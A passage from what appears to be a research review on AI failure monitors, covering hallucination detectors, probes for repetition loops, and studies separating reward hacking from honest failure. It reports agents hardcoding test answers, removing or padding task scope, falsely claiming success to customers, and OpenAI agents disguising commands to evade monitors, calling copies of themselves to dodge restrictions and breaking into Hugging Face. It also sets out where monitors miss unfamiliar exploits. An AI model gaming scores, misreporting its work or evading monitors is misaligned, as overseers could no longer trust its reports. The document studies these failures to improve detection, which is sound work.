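| Miss rate | 50% ± 34 | 36% ± 25 | 31% ± 23 |

Without the invitation, persistent errors received a higher average score than recoverable ones, and the detectors missed both types about equally often. This is probably because many persistent errors are guesses that vary from one sample to the next. With the invitation, most of the doubtful cases move to the third column. The remaining persistent errors are ones the model asserts even when it could say "I don't know", and the detectors missed half of them.

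These differences are uncertain because the methods vary so much. The scores of 0.61 and 0.54 differ by much less than either standard deviation, and the 0.61 comes from the roughly 2% of wrong answers labelled as admitted uncertainty. The 50% miss rate also comes from a small group, the roughly 4% of errors that remained persistent. All seven methods were tested on the same questions, so most of them may still have ranked the types in the same order, but averages and standard deviations cannot show that.

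Kim and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly measure expressed doubt, and they count a high score in the third column as a failure because an answer that admits doubt is not a hallucination. This seems too harsh, because a question gets the third label if the model expresses doubt under any tested condition, even if it answered the original question confidently and wrongly. A detector is correct to flag such an answer. The separate labels are still useful, because a detector could get a good overall score on these cases while missing the answers that a model never doubts.

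### Which signal suits which error

The seven uncertainty methods use three kinds of signal. Verbal signals are expressions of doubt in the answer. Semantic signals measure whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. Internal signals come from the model's hidden activity, such as its attention weights.

Verbal signals were the best at detecting admitted uncertainty and the worst at detecting persistent errors, whose wording contains no doubt. Internal signals were the best of the three at detecting persistent errors, and detected them more often than recoverable ones. Methods based on semantic signals corrected the most recoverable errors. This fits the idea that each failure mode needs its own measurement, but the groups are very small and they overlap. The verbal group has two methods, one of which is also in the internal group, and another method is both semantic and internal. A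 different choice of methods could change the ranking.

The difference in repair rates is much clearer. Of the errors they flagged, uncertainty-based methods corrected an average of 30% of the recoverable ones and 4% of the persistent ones, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for each. The invitation to admit doubt hardly changed these rates.

One could object that the result is circular, because rewording fails on persistent errors by definition. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods did not use the rewordings that defined the labels, and that the gap also appeared for methods that change how the model computes its answer instead of rewording the question. This answers most of the objection, but any method that draws more samples from the same model still repeats part of the test that defined the labels.

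Only methods that supply outside knowledge corrected a clearly useful share of persistent errors, about 20%. Like Cheang and colleagues, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) recommends external evidence for errors that come from a wrong association. Even the outside-knowledge methods corrected more recoverable errors than persistent ones, perhaps because the material they supplied did not always contain the missing fact. They also flagged all types of error at similar rates, so they spent effort supplying outside knowledge for errors that rewording the question might have fixed.

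These results support premise 4 better than premise 2. The type of error predicts which repair is likely to work, but there is only weak evidence that it moves uncertainty scores in a particular direction. However, the rewording test needs the correct answer to label errors by type. A monitor that needs to classify errors would not have that answer, so it would have to infer the type from other signals, which is harder than it might seem from the comparison of repair rates.

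Few researchers separate confident errors from uncertain ones. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 35% defined it as a confident error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

A model's uncertainty can change as it reasons step by step. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning fails in two ways. In early commitment, the model settles on a wrong path early and stays on it. In lasting uncertainty, the model never settles, and signs of trouble build up until the end. They call this second mode "persistent uncertainty", but it is unrelated to persistent errors.

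Their method computes five measures from only one response and the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens at each position. The table shows these measures for two invented positions, each with four candidate tokens.

| Measure | Clear choice (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | Close call (0.50, 0.46, 0.03, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Gap between the top two | 0.96 | 0.04 |
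| Negative log of the top probability | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Tokens needed to reach 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Share of tokens with at least 90% of the top probability | 25% | 50% |

Thoria and colleagues took the average and the extreme of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and over the whole response. For each of these windows, they trained a simple classifier on the resulting ten numbers to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They compared windows by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a monitor finds most of the failures without flagging many correct answers. A random score has an area equal to the failure rate.

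If an early window predicts failure better than the whole response, the best such window marks the "commitment point". For Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the area was 0.43 for the first 256 tokens and 0.37 for the whole response. For Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, the whole response predicted failure better, with an area of 0.82 compared with about 0.76 for the first 128 tokens.

The researchers report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 pairs of a model and a dataset. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the prediction was bound to hold for all 14 pairs that showed early commitment. The researchers put a pair in that group when its best early window beat the whole response, which is also what they predicted for the group. The other nine pairs showed lasting uncertainty. The prediction for them held in six pairs, and the three exceptions were very close to zero.

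The effect is also small. Across the 14 pairs with early commitment, the best early window improved the area by a pooled average of 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.020. Choosing the best of several windows tends to inflate this figure. For most individual pairs, the interval included zero.

Early windows could also do better even if the model never commits to a path. A hard question may make the first few sentences uncertain, and averaging over a thousand routine tokens would then dilute that signal. To test whether the model had committed, researchers could stop it at the proposed commitment point, generate many continuations from there, and check whether they nearly always reach the same answer.

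The main limitation for a monitor is that a typed alert has to describe a single run, but the modes mostly describe whole pairs of a model and a dataset. The exception is Gemma 4 31B on competition mathematics, which Thoria and colleagues split into four difficulty levels and counted as four of the 23 pairs. Some wrong answers in a pair labelled as early commitment may come from lasting uncertainty. A model's mode also changes with the task. The largest Qwen model they tested showed early commitment on competition mathematics but lasting uncertainty on graduate science questions and programming.

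Thoria and colleagues also tested whether early commitment changes which signals are useful. A model that commits early to a wrong path may reach the same wrong answer in every sample, so self-consistency should be less useful and the uncertainty within a single response should add more. They drew 15 responses per question from three models on graduate science questions. In all three, agreement among the responses predicted failure far better than single-response uncertainty, with an area under the curve of about 0.78 against 0.42. Combining the two added 0.026 for the model with early commitment, and 0.035 and 0.045 for the two with lasting uncertainty. The theory predicts the largest gain for the model with early commitment, but that model had the smallest, although the test had only 198 questions and the interval for each gain included zero.

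### Detecting a failure before it starts

Whether a monitor can prevent a failure or only record it depends on when the signal appears. AUROC usually doesn't account for this timing. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They marked the token where each loop began and tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it writes.

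A rule that fires only when a response reaches its length limit had an AUROC above 0.998 on all three models tested, because almost every response that long was a loop. The rule can never give advance warning, because by the time it fires, the loop has filled the rest of the response. Probes with similarly high AUROCs also differed in how often they gave advance warning. Their AUROC was above 0.99 on both Apertus and Mistral, but among the loops that set off an alarm, the first alarm came before the loop in 66% of cases on Apertus and only 26% on Mistral. Within Apertus, the AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the share of the 256 tokens before a loop that the probe flagged varied sevenfold between layers.

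Loops are also a clearer case of opposite signatures than repeated wrong answers are. Once a loop starts, the model becomes very confident about each next token, so De Negri and colleagues reversed the usual uncertainty score and treated low entropy as suspicious. On Apertus, this gave an AUROC of 0.997. Low entropy is a good sign of a loop because ordinary text seldom stays so predictable for long. Agreement among short answers is a less reliable sign of error because correct ones often agree perfectly too. However, entropy falls mainly after the repetition has begun, and on Apertus the first alarm came before the loop only 11% of the time.

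## When an agent games its score and when it merely fails

A repetition loop is easy to confirm by reading the text. It is harder to tell whether an agent that seems to have finished its work only made mistakes or engaged in reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Kezendirane built the order-checking task from the opening example to study this distinction, and started from three scripted runs. In each run, as in that example, the visible score is 1.0 but only three of the six entries are correct, so real progress is 0.5 and the gap is 0.5.

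| Run | What the agent did | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | Checked all six orders, but got two quantities wrong and left out a piece of evidence | 1.0 |
| Unsupported completion | Checked three orders, then marked all six complete | 0.5 |
| Scope exclusion | Checked three orders, then removed the other three from the list that the score covers | 0.5 |

A monitor that used the gap as its suspicion score would give all three runs the same score. The agent's final report is no better as evidence of gaming, because it is literally true after the scope exclusion but overstates the work's accuracy after the honest failure.

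### Replaying and repairing a run

To label a run, Kezendirane's program replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the simulated order system and checks that every result matches the record. It counts the run as an exploit attempt if the replay includes either removing a required order that the agent has not yet dealt with or marking an order complete when no entry cites evidence for it.

The program then undoes the manipulation in the final state and recalculates the score, which gives the last column of the table. For the scope exclusion, it puts the three missing orders back on the list, and the score falls from 3/3 to 3/6. For the unsupported completion, it clears the three unsupported marks, and the score falls from 6/6 to 3/6. The honest failure has nothing to undo, so its score stays at 1.0. An attempt counts as successful only if undoing it lowers the score. An agent that removes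 an order but later restores it and does the work has made an attempt but gained nothing.

The repair uses the list of required orders and the delivery records but not the correct quantities, so an operator with a complete log could apply it to live work. However, someone has to list the forms of manipulation in advance. The labels also describe what an agent did and not why, so an agent that marks an order complete because it is confused gets the same label as one that does so to raise its score.

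### Gaps that come from ordinary failure

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The benchmark gives coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that check each feature on its own and hidden tests that combine the features.

Two of their cases show how much this definition covers. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Another agent wrote a database in which every feature worked alone but the features could not share information. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the database as a natural result of working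 on one feature at a time, not deliberate hacking. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. Their finding that gaps grow with program size may therefore mostly reflect how hard large programs are to design.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) had three coding agents each attempt 145 clearly specified programming problems. Nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. When checked by hand, two were reward hacks, three used a shortcut that works only for some inputs, and four were legitimate attempts with an ordinary flaw, such as a missed edge case. Other hacks failed the visible tests too, so a low score does not rule out manipulation.

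Language models that read the submitted code did much better. They classified each submission as a reward hack, a partial shortcut or a legitimate attempt, and two of the seven models made no errors on the clearly specified problems. Gabor and colleagues had only 12 true cases among 308 submissions, too few to rank the better models. The task was also fairly easy, because a short program with the test answers written into it is easy to tell apart from a real solution.

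### What the monitors caught

Kezendirane ran five studies and fixed the plan for each before its data existed. The first two used 60 runs by an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The agent was not told to cheat. Each run had four required orders. There were 14 exploit attempts, 12 of them successful, 35 honest failures and nine honest successes. The other two runs contained another kind of manipulation, which Kezendirane analysed separately.

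The monitors were Llama 3.1 8B itself and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model. Both received the same inputs and flagged a run if its suspicion score was about 0.5 or higher. Kezendirane compared two prompts. With the one-question prompt, the monitor fills in a checklist of suspicious actions and then rates how likely it is that the agent manipulated the score. With the two-question prompt, it separately scores whether the agent completed the task and whether it manipulated the visible score, and only the second score can raise an alert. The AUROC in the table compares the exploit attempts with the 29 honest failures whose score exceeded their real progress.

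| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, one question | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, two questions | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
| Gemini, one question | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.84 |
| Gemini, two questions | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

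The two-question prompt removed all of the 8B monitor's false alarms but also most of its correct ones. The AUROC did not improve, so the change was much like raising the threshold. A 3B monitor caught two exploit attempts with the one-question prompt and none with the two-question prompt.

This is weak support for typed alerts. Asking separately about failure and manipulation is the simplest way to make a monitor tell them apart, but it helped neither model do so. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the question, because the definition of manipulation also changed. The one-question prompt limits manipulation to the two known actions, while the two-question prompt includes any action that raises the score without real progress.

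The results do not favour a single score either. The gap could not separate the two kinds of failure in the scripted runs, and the 8B monitor's single suspicion score separated them poorly. Changing the model made a larger difference than changing the prompt. With two questions, Gemini caught the four exploit attempts that the 8B monitor caught and five more. If the two monitors were equally good, all five differences would favour the same monitor only about 6% of the time.

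The evidence for Gemini's advantage is still weak. Its AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.93, which overlaps with the 8B monitor's 0.53 to 0.77. The interval for the share of exploit attempts it caught runs from 39% to 84%, and its actual false alarm rate on honest failures could be as high as 15%. Gemini was also much better at the task itself, completing nine of ten tasks as an agent in a calibration study, while the 8B model completed two. But the models also differ in size, design and training, and the experiment cannot show which difference mattered.

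### Direct evidence and who reads it

The two fixed rules search the log of the agent's actions for the two known forms of manipulation. The rules are typed by design, since each one corresponds to a particular form. Their perfect catch rate is unsurprising, because they apply nearly the same tests that define an exploit attempt. Kezendirane treats them as a reference point, not a competitor. Their results show that the log contains enough information to separate manipulation from honest failure.

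The same information did not help the language models overall, although it helped a program written to use it. In the results above, the monitors received the log plus a list of derived facts, such as which removed orders belonged to the task and what evidence existed when the agent marked an order complete. With the one-question prompt and only the log, the 8B monitor caught 10 exploit attempts and flagged 10 honest failures. Adding the derived facts raised these numbers to 13 and 20. With the same addition, Gemini caught fewer exploit attempts, dropping from 11 to 9 with the two-question prompt and from 10 to 6 with the one-question prompt.

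A larger test also favours direct evidence. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) used 456 agent runs that people had checked for reward hacking to test whether a monitor could tell runs that used a loophole from runs that merely had one available. A method based on records from the computer system that ran the test was 96% accurate. A detector that read only the agent's transcript was 36% accurate, because a transcript does not record everything that happened to the files and the score.

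Records like these still sometimes need interpretation. An agent that copies a published answer and one that works it out may submit identical files, both in the permitted way. Zheng and colleagues pass such cases to a separate model, which judges the relevant part of the record but cannot change the record.

Designers can also measure success and misconduct separately from the start. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that repair broken online services. One automatic check measures whether the service recovers, and another measures whether the repair survives a restart, stays within the permitted changes and leaves protected data intact. Emptying a queue of waiting requests might restore the service but would fail the second check. The main score combines both checks into a single pass or fail, but the two results would help distinguish an agent that couldn't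 repair the service from one that took a harmful shortcut.

### False alarms on ordinary work

The 8B monitor's false alarms had little to do with inflated scores. With the one-question prompt, it flagged 15 of the 29 honest failures whose scores overstated their real progress, and five of the six whose scores did not. Kezendirane's fourth study tested this on a larger set of 300 runs by a 3-billion-parameter agent, including 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes.

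In 160 of the 162 honest failures, the score was below real progress because the agent did correct work but didn't mark it complete. Manipulation and entering a wrong quantity both push the score above real progress. The sign of the gap between score and progress would therefore distinguish manipulation from forgetting to mark an order, but not from entering a wrong quantity.

With one question, the 8B monitor flagged 48% of the honest failures and 35% of the honest successes. With two questions, it flagged 30% and 26%. Something common in ordinary work therefore triggered most of its alerts. The study could not test how well the monitor detects manipulation, because only four runs contained an exploit attempt and only one honest failure had a score higher than its real progress.

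Such rarity is a problem in practice too. *Occamy-1.0* is an open model for office work, and its developers screen agent runs for reward hacking before using them as training data. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four cases of hacking, all on the same task. On those runs, a monitor with Gemini's rates from the two-question prompt would catch two or three of the four hacks and raise about 99 false alarms, since Gemini flagged one of the 44 honest runs in Kezendirane's sample. More than 97% of the monitor's alerts would be wrong, even though it separates the two kinds of failure fairly well.

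### An exploit that no prompt named

Kezendirane also held back one form of manipulation, called scope padding, to test the monitors on something unfamiliar. Neither the rules nor any prompt mentions it. Suppose an agent has finished two of its four required orders, for a score of 2/4. It then adds two easy orders from outside the task to its list and completes them. Its score rises to 4/6, though it has made no further progress on the task.

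Gemini flagged none of the five scripted padding runs in the first test. It described the extra orders correctly in 16 of 20 explanations but classified the run as an incomplete task. That classification was right under the one-question prompt, which counted only the two known actions as manipulation, but wrong under the two-question prompt, because padding raises the score without real progress. The two-question prompt included a category for other kinds of gaming, so a missing label did not cause the error.

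With the one-question prompt, the 8B monitor flagged all five padding runs, but its explanations were false. They stated that the agent had removed required orders or had marked the extra orders complete without checking them, but neither had happened.

A fifth study repeated the test with 25 new padding runs and 25 honest failures that had the same number of unfinished orders.

| Monitor, reading only the log | Padding runs flagged | Honest failures flagged |
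|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, one question | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Gemini, two questions | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Two fixed rules | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The 8B monitor's flags were all correct, but all 25 of its explanations again described a removal that never took place. It seems to have reacted to any change in the list of orders and misread additions as removals. A useful further test would be honest runs in which the agent changes the list for a good reason, since a monitor that reacts to any change would flag those too. When Kezendirane added the derived facts, the 8B monitor still flagged every padding run but also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

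An alert based on the 8B monitor's explanation would send an engineer to look for removed orders when none were missing. A typed alert can therefore be right to flag a run but give the wrong type of failure. Gemini's description contained enough for a person to recognise the manipulation, but its output would not have triggered an alert to prompt anyone to read it. All 35 padding runs across the studies came from a single script, so these patterns may not hold for other unfamiliar exploits.

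Deciding that padding is manipulation requires working out what the score would have been without the extra orders. Kezendirane's labelling program does this calculation, and a monitor could be prompted to do it too. Nobody has tested whether that would help.

### Confident claims of success

A related distinction depends on what the agent tells its user. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents handled requests such as flight changes and refunds. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 were false successes, in which the agent said it had completed the task but the records showed it had not. In another 753, the agent admitted it could not finish or handed the customer over to a person. Advani calls these honest failures. Kezendirane uses the term more broadly, to include cases where an agent wrongly believes it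 has succeeded.

Five language models, each with five different prompts, judged whether the task was complete. With their estimate of failure as the suspicion score, the AUROC for false successes against admitted failures was between 0.18 and 0.30 in all 25 combinations. This means the judges rated the admitted failure as more suspicious than the false success in about 70% to 82% of pairs. False successes are more urgent for an operator, because a customer who hears that a refund is on its way has no reason to complain.

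The judges' suspicion scores do little to distinguish false successes from real ones, although these figures make false successes look like the opposite of admitted failures. An admitted failure raises suspicion, while a false success leaves it close to its normal value. The AUROC for false successes against real successes was between 0.46 and 0.64, and giving the judges the full task specification did not raise it above 0.64. They need evidence of whether the agent changed the records.

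A simple classifier trained on the words in labelled conversations reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test runs but about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging 10% of runs. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.69 or lower.

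### Misses and false alarms by type of misbehaviour

Most of these studies have few cases of manipulation. *AutoMonitor-Bench* has many more, though they are more artificial. Yang and colleagues assembled 3,010 test cases in pairs, with one acceptable and one unacceptable response to each request. They fall into three groups:

- Safety violations (1,172 cases), such as insecure code or help with a harmful request.
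- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), in which a misleading hint leads the model to a wrong answer.
- Specification gaming (876 cases), in which the model exploits a flaw in how someone will evaluate its work.

Across the 22 monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Monitors with similar overall miss rates can differ widely by type of failure. GPT-4o mini missed 36% of all misbehaviour and Qwen3-14B missed 30%, but GPT-4o mini missed 49% of safety violations and 29% of sycophancy, while Qwen3-14B missed 14% and 49%. An operator worried mainly about insecure code should choose differently from one worried about flattery, and neither could tell from the overall rates which monitor to choose.

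Different blind spots can also be a reason to combine suspicion scores, because averaging the scores of several monitors built in different ways can detect more than any one monitor alone.

Yang and colleagues tested two main prompts. The first asks the monitor only whether misbehaviour occurred, while the second also asks it to name the category and quote its evidence, which makes the result close to a typed alert. The table compares two monitors.

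| | Missed, yes or no only | False alarms, yes or no only | Missed, with category and evidence | False alarms, with category and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | | | | |
| Safety violations | 6% | 40% | 1% | 66% |
| Sycophancy and bias | 24% | 18% | 17% | 36% |
| Specification gaming | 21% | 55% | 5% | 75% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | |
| Safety violations | 14% | 52% | 4% | 47% |
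| Sycophancy and bias | 49% | 14% | 41% | 11% |
| Specification gaming | 38% | 47% | 22% | 48% |

If a monitor flags cases at random, its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 100%, whatever share it flags. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking for a category and evidence reduced misses in every group, but false alarms rose by more, so the sum got worse. For specification gaming, it went from 76% to 80%, not far from random. For Qwen3-14B, the sum fell in all three groups, including from 85% to 70% for gaming. A more detailed question can therefore improve a monitor, but it can also just make it flag more cases. The longer prompt differs from the short one in several other ways, so asking for a category may not have caused these changes.

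Training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour did not reliably help it detect another. After Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on insecure code, its miss rate for safety violations in code fell from 59% to 0%, but its miss rate for gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. Part of this rise came from the monitor flagging unfamiliar cases less often in general, since false alarms on the same gaming tasks fell from 35% to 6%. Training on all the available data, which included no gaming, gave a miss rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 7% on these tasks. The two rates add up to slightly less than before training, but a monitor that misses 70% of gaming would be a poor safeguard against it.

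The benchmark largely leaves out the comparison at the centre of Kezendirane's work. To create the gaming cases, Yang and colleagues added a temptation to an ordinary task, such as a statement that the system would trust the model's own report of whether its tests had passed. They labelled a response acceptable if it matched the correct answer. They kept only requests with a clear contrast between an acceptable and a gaming response, because people often cannot tell gaming from incompetence in natural failures. The 55% false alarm rate for gaming in the table therefore applies to correct responses. The rate on honest failures could be higher still, but these cases cannot measure it.

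## How a monitor that names the failure is built

A monitor's score and explanation are separate outputs, so it can describe a failure correctly and still raise no alert, as Gemini did with the padded order lists. Designers of typed alerts have to decide what the monitor reports, which part of the report triggers an alert, and how to handle failures that fit none of the types.

In an invented session, the order-checking agent again has six orders. It marks two complete without opening their delivery records. It opens the other four records, but one has an unfamiliar layout, and the agent reads a quantity of 40 as 400. The session contains two failures that call for different responses. The table shows how four designs, from least to most detailed, might report the session.

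| Design | What the alert contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One score with a written reason | 0.8; "marked orders 5 and 6 complete without opening their records" | The misread quantity, and a label that a program can sort by |
| One score with a category and severity | 0.8; unsupported completion; high severity | The misread quantity, and which orders to check |
| Separate detectors with separate thresholds | Unsupported completion 0.9 (threshold 0.7); unfamiliar input 0.65 (threshold 0.6) | Which orders to check |
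| First-stage score that triggers a diagnosis | Both failures, the orders affected and the log entries that show them | Nothing here, but sessions that pass the first stage get no diagnosis |

A written reason is the easiest to add because it takes one more line in the monitor's prompt. It can describe any failure, including one that nobody foresaw. But the reason may not be what produced the score. The small monitor in Kezendirane's study correctly flagged the padded lists, but its reasons described removals that never happened. A reader therefore has to check the reason against the log.

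A category and a severity level let a program choose who receives the alert. Unsupported completion might go to the team that runs the agent, and suspected data theft to the security team. If a session contains two failures and the monitor may choose only one category, the alert will omit the less obvious failure, though designers can avoid this by allowing several categories. Using a single threshold for every category is a harder problem to work around. A monitor that raises alerts above 0.5 will not report a session it scores at 0.3 for deleting a customer database, though many operators would want to look at it.

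Separate detectors solve this problem because each has its own threshold. An operator could accept false alarms on 2% of normal sessions from the detector for destructive actions, but only 0.2% from the one for clumsy tool use. False alarms add up across detectors, but five detectors that each flag 1% of normal sessions flag at most 5% in total. The operator can set these thresholds using only normal sessions, but needs examples of each failure type to measure how many failures each detector misses, which is hard for rare types.

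The staged design saves computation. Suppose 100,000 sessions include 100 failures. The first stage catches 90 of them and flags 5% of the normal sessions, so about 5,085 sessions go on to diagnosis. The diagnosis confirms 72 of the 90 failures and wrongly reports a failure in 1% of the normal sessions it examines, or about 50. People then receive 122 alerts, 59% of them correct. If diagnosing a session takes 20 times as much computation as the first check, the whole system uses about a tenth of the computation needed to diagnose every session.

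In this example the first stage catches 90% of failures, but only 72% reach a person. An operator therefore needs the miss rate of the whole system, preferably for each type of failure. For instance, if the first stage treats only long runs as suspicious, it will discard every session in which the agent gave up early, and better diagnosis at a later stage cannot recover those sessions.

### Separate detectors in an auditing system

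In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) built a monitor close to the separate-detector design. It watches an AI system that examines company accounts for missing liabilities. The researchers generated ten documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, for each of 120 fictional companies. For 100 of the companies they made two versions, one clean and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or an impossible date. The other 20 had only a clean version, which gives 220 runs.

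The monitor sorts its checks in two ways. One is by what they evaluate:

- Quality: whether the result is correct.
- Suitability: whether the system followed its instructions and the proper process.
- Efficiency: whether the result was worth the time, computation and human checking it took.

Checks can also be divided by scope. A within-run check compares the documents in one run with each other, and a cross-run check compares a run with other runs. A structural check looks for gaps between parts of the system, such as documents that one part received but another never processed.

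Most of the statistical checks flag a reading that is more than two standard deviations from the average, but timing checks require three. In a run of ten documents, no document can reach the three-deviation threshold, because an unusual document itself raises both the average and the standard deviation. Even one that differs enormously from nine identical documents is only about 2.8 standard deviations from the average. The efficiency check that always used this threshold produced no findings. Cross-run checks avoid the problem by leaving out the run being checked when they calculate the average and standard deviation.

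According to Boston and colleagues, quality checks flag only unusually low readings, and efficiency checks flag only unusually high ones. An agent that gives up early uses little time and computation, so the efficiency checks would not flag it, and another check would have to detect the missing work.

Each finding gets one of four severity levels, adapted from an American military safety standard. Level 1 means the whole process is compromised and should stop. Level 2 means a person must review the result before anyone relies on it. Level 3 means the result is degraded but usable, and level 4 means the failure hardly matters. Fixed rules then route the findings, and in this experiment the rules used only severity.

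| Check | Findings | Severity level | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted data does not match the document | 10,057 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Two other within-run checks | 79 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Unusual concentration of time in one stage | 74 | 3 | Automatic tracking |
| Unusually incomplete extraction compared with other runs | 23 | 2 | Person |
| Expected documents missing | 220 | 2 | Person |

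The rules cut 10,453 findings to 243 for human review, a 43-fold reduction. But 220 of those are the same false lead, reported once in every run. The simulator had counted hidden files created by Apple's operating system, which raised the expected number of documents from ten to 20. Boston and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, although elsewhere they describe the finding as a gap in the system's integration. They do not report what a person found on investigating the other 23 findings.

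The 10,057 findings in the first row also have a single cause, and this one was a real defect. The system read every document as if it were an invoice. That is probably the most important thing for an engineer to know about the system, but because the findings were rated level 3, all of them went to automatic tracking, while people received 220 copies of a false lead. Grouping repeated findings by cause before routing them would have reduced 10,277 findings to two, and a person could have looked at both.

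The designers set each check's severity level in advance, so the levels don't measure how much harm a failure did. Boston and colleagues report that 24% of cross-run findings were at level 2, but that is just the share that came from the extraction check, which the designers had set to level 2. The levels are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that a check's scope determines how severe its findings are.

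The monitor detected none of the 100 planted errors, since its findings looked the same for clean and faulty documents. The auditing system also reported no errors, partly because the component meant to compare related documents never received them. Boston and colleagues argue that structural defects like these hide smaller errors and that engineers should fix them first. This is sensible advice for a system as broken as theirs, but the experiment gives no evidence that naming types of failure helps find the smaller errors.

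Variation between runs distinguished fixed defects from occasional ones, rather than revealing the errors as the researchers had expected. The document-matching check produced about 46 findings in every run, while the cross-run checks averaged 0.44 per run, with a standard deviation 1.25 times that average. Much of this difference in variation follows from rarity alone, since purely random events averaging 0.44 per run would have a standard deviation about 1.5 times the average. Still, an identical count in every run is a useful sign that the cause lies in the system rather than the task.

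Four of the five authors work at Reins AI, whose business is making AI agents reliable, so their advice to deploy monitoring early is also in their employer's interest.

### From one reviewer to several stages at OpenAI

During 2026, OpenAI changed its monitoring of its own agents from a single reviewer to a staged design. In March, it described a monitor that used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to read the sessions of its internal coding agents. The monitor received the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and written reasoning, and graded what it found by severity. The behaviours it detected included agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

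SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, or at most about one in 10,000, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

These figures show that a severity scale can reduce an enormous volume of work to few enough alerts for people to investigate, but they do not show how many failures the monitor missed. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring only about failures that employees notice. It raised no top-level alerts, which could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor did not recognise scheming.

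The staged design followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token. When they detect an anomaly, automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and tool use for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. The system therefore checks for specific types of failure at the second stage, after a more general signal has flagged the session. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors.

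High-priority alerts page the security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the activity. Like the automatic stops for outside developers, this rule doesn't depend on the type of failure. Knowing the type can still help the teams decide what to check first. To rule out data theft, for example, they can start with network traffic and file access.

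OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers in place by October: probes that read internal activity, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. A human response follows them. The March monitor examined actions after they happened, whereas probes that run at every token could in principle raise an alarm before an agent finishes what it is doing.

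OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says OpenAI has extended a parallel system to all outside use of Astra that involves tools. The overview also shows how hard it is to interpret a count of alerts. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Better behaviour and better concealment both lower the number of flags, so the fall alone does not show that Astra is better aligned. OpenAI does have other evidence that it is, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries.

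### Failures outside every category

A monitor that must choose among known types will mislabel a new type of failure, possibly with great confidence. In the earlier example, ordinary readings centre on 0, loops on +3 and early exits on −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose instructions hidden in a web page take over an agent and make it send hundreds of messages, which produces a reading of +12. That reading is about 50 trillion times as likely in a loop as in an ordinary run. Because the monitor can choose only among the three original possibilities, it will report a loop with near certainty.

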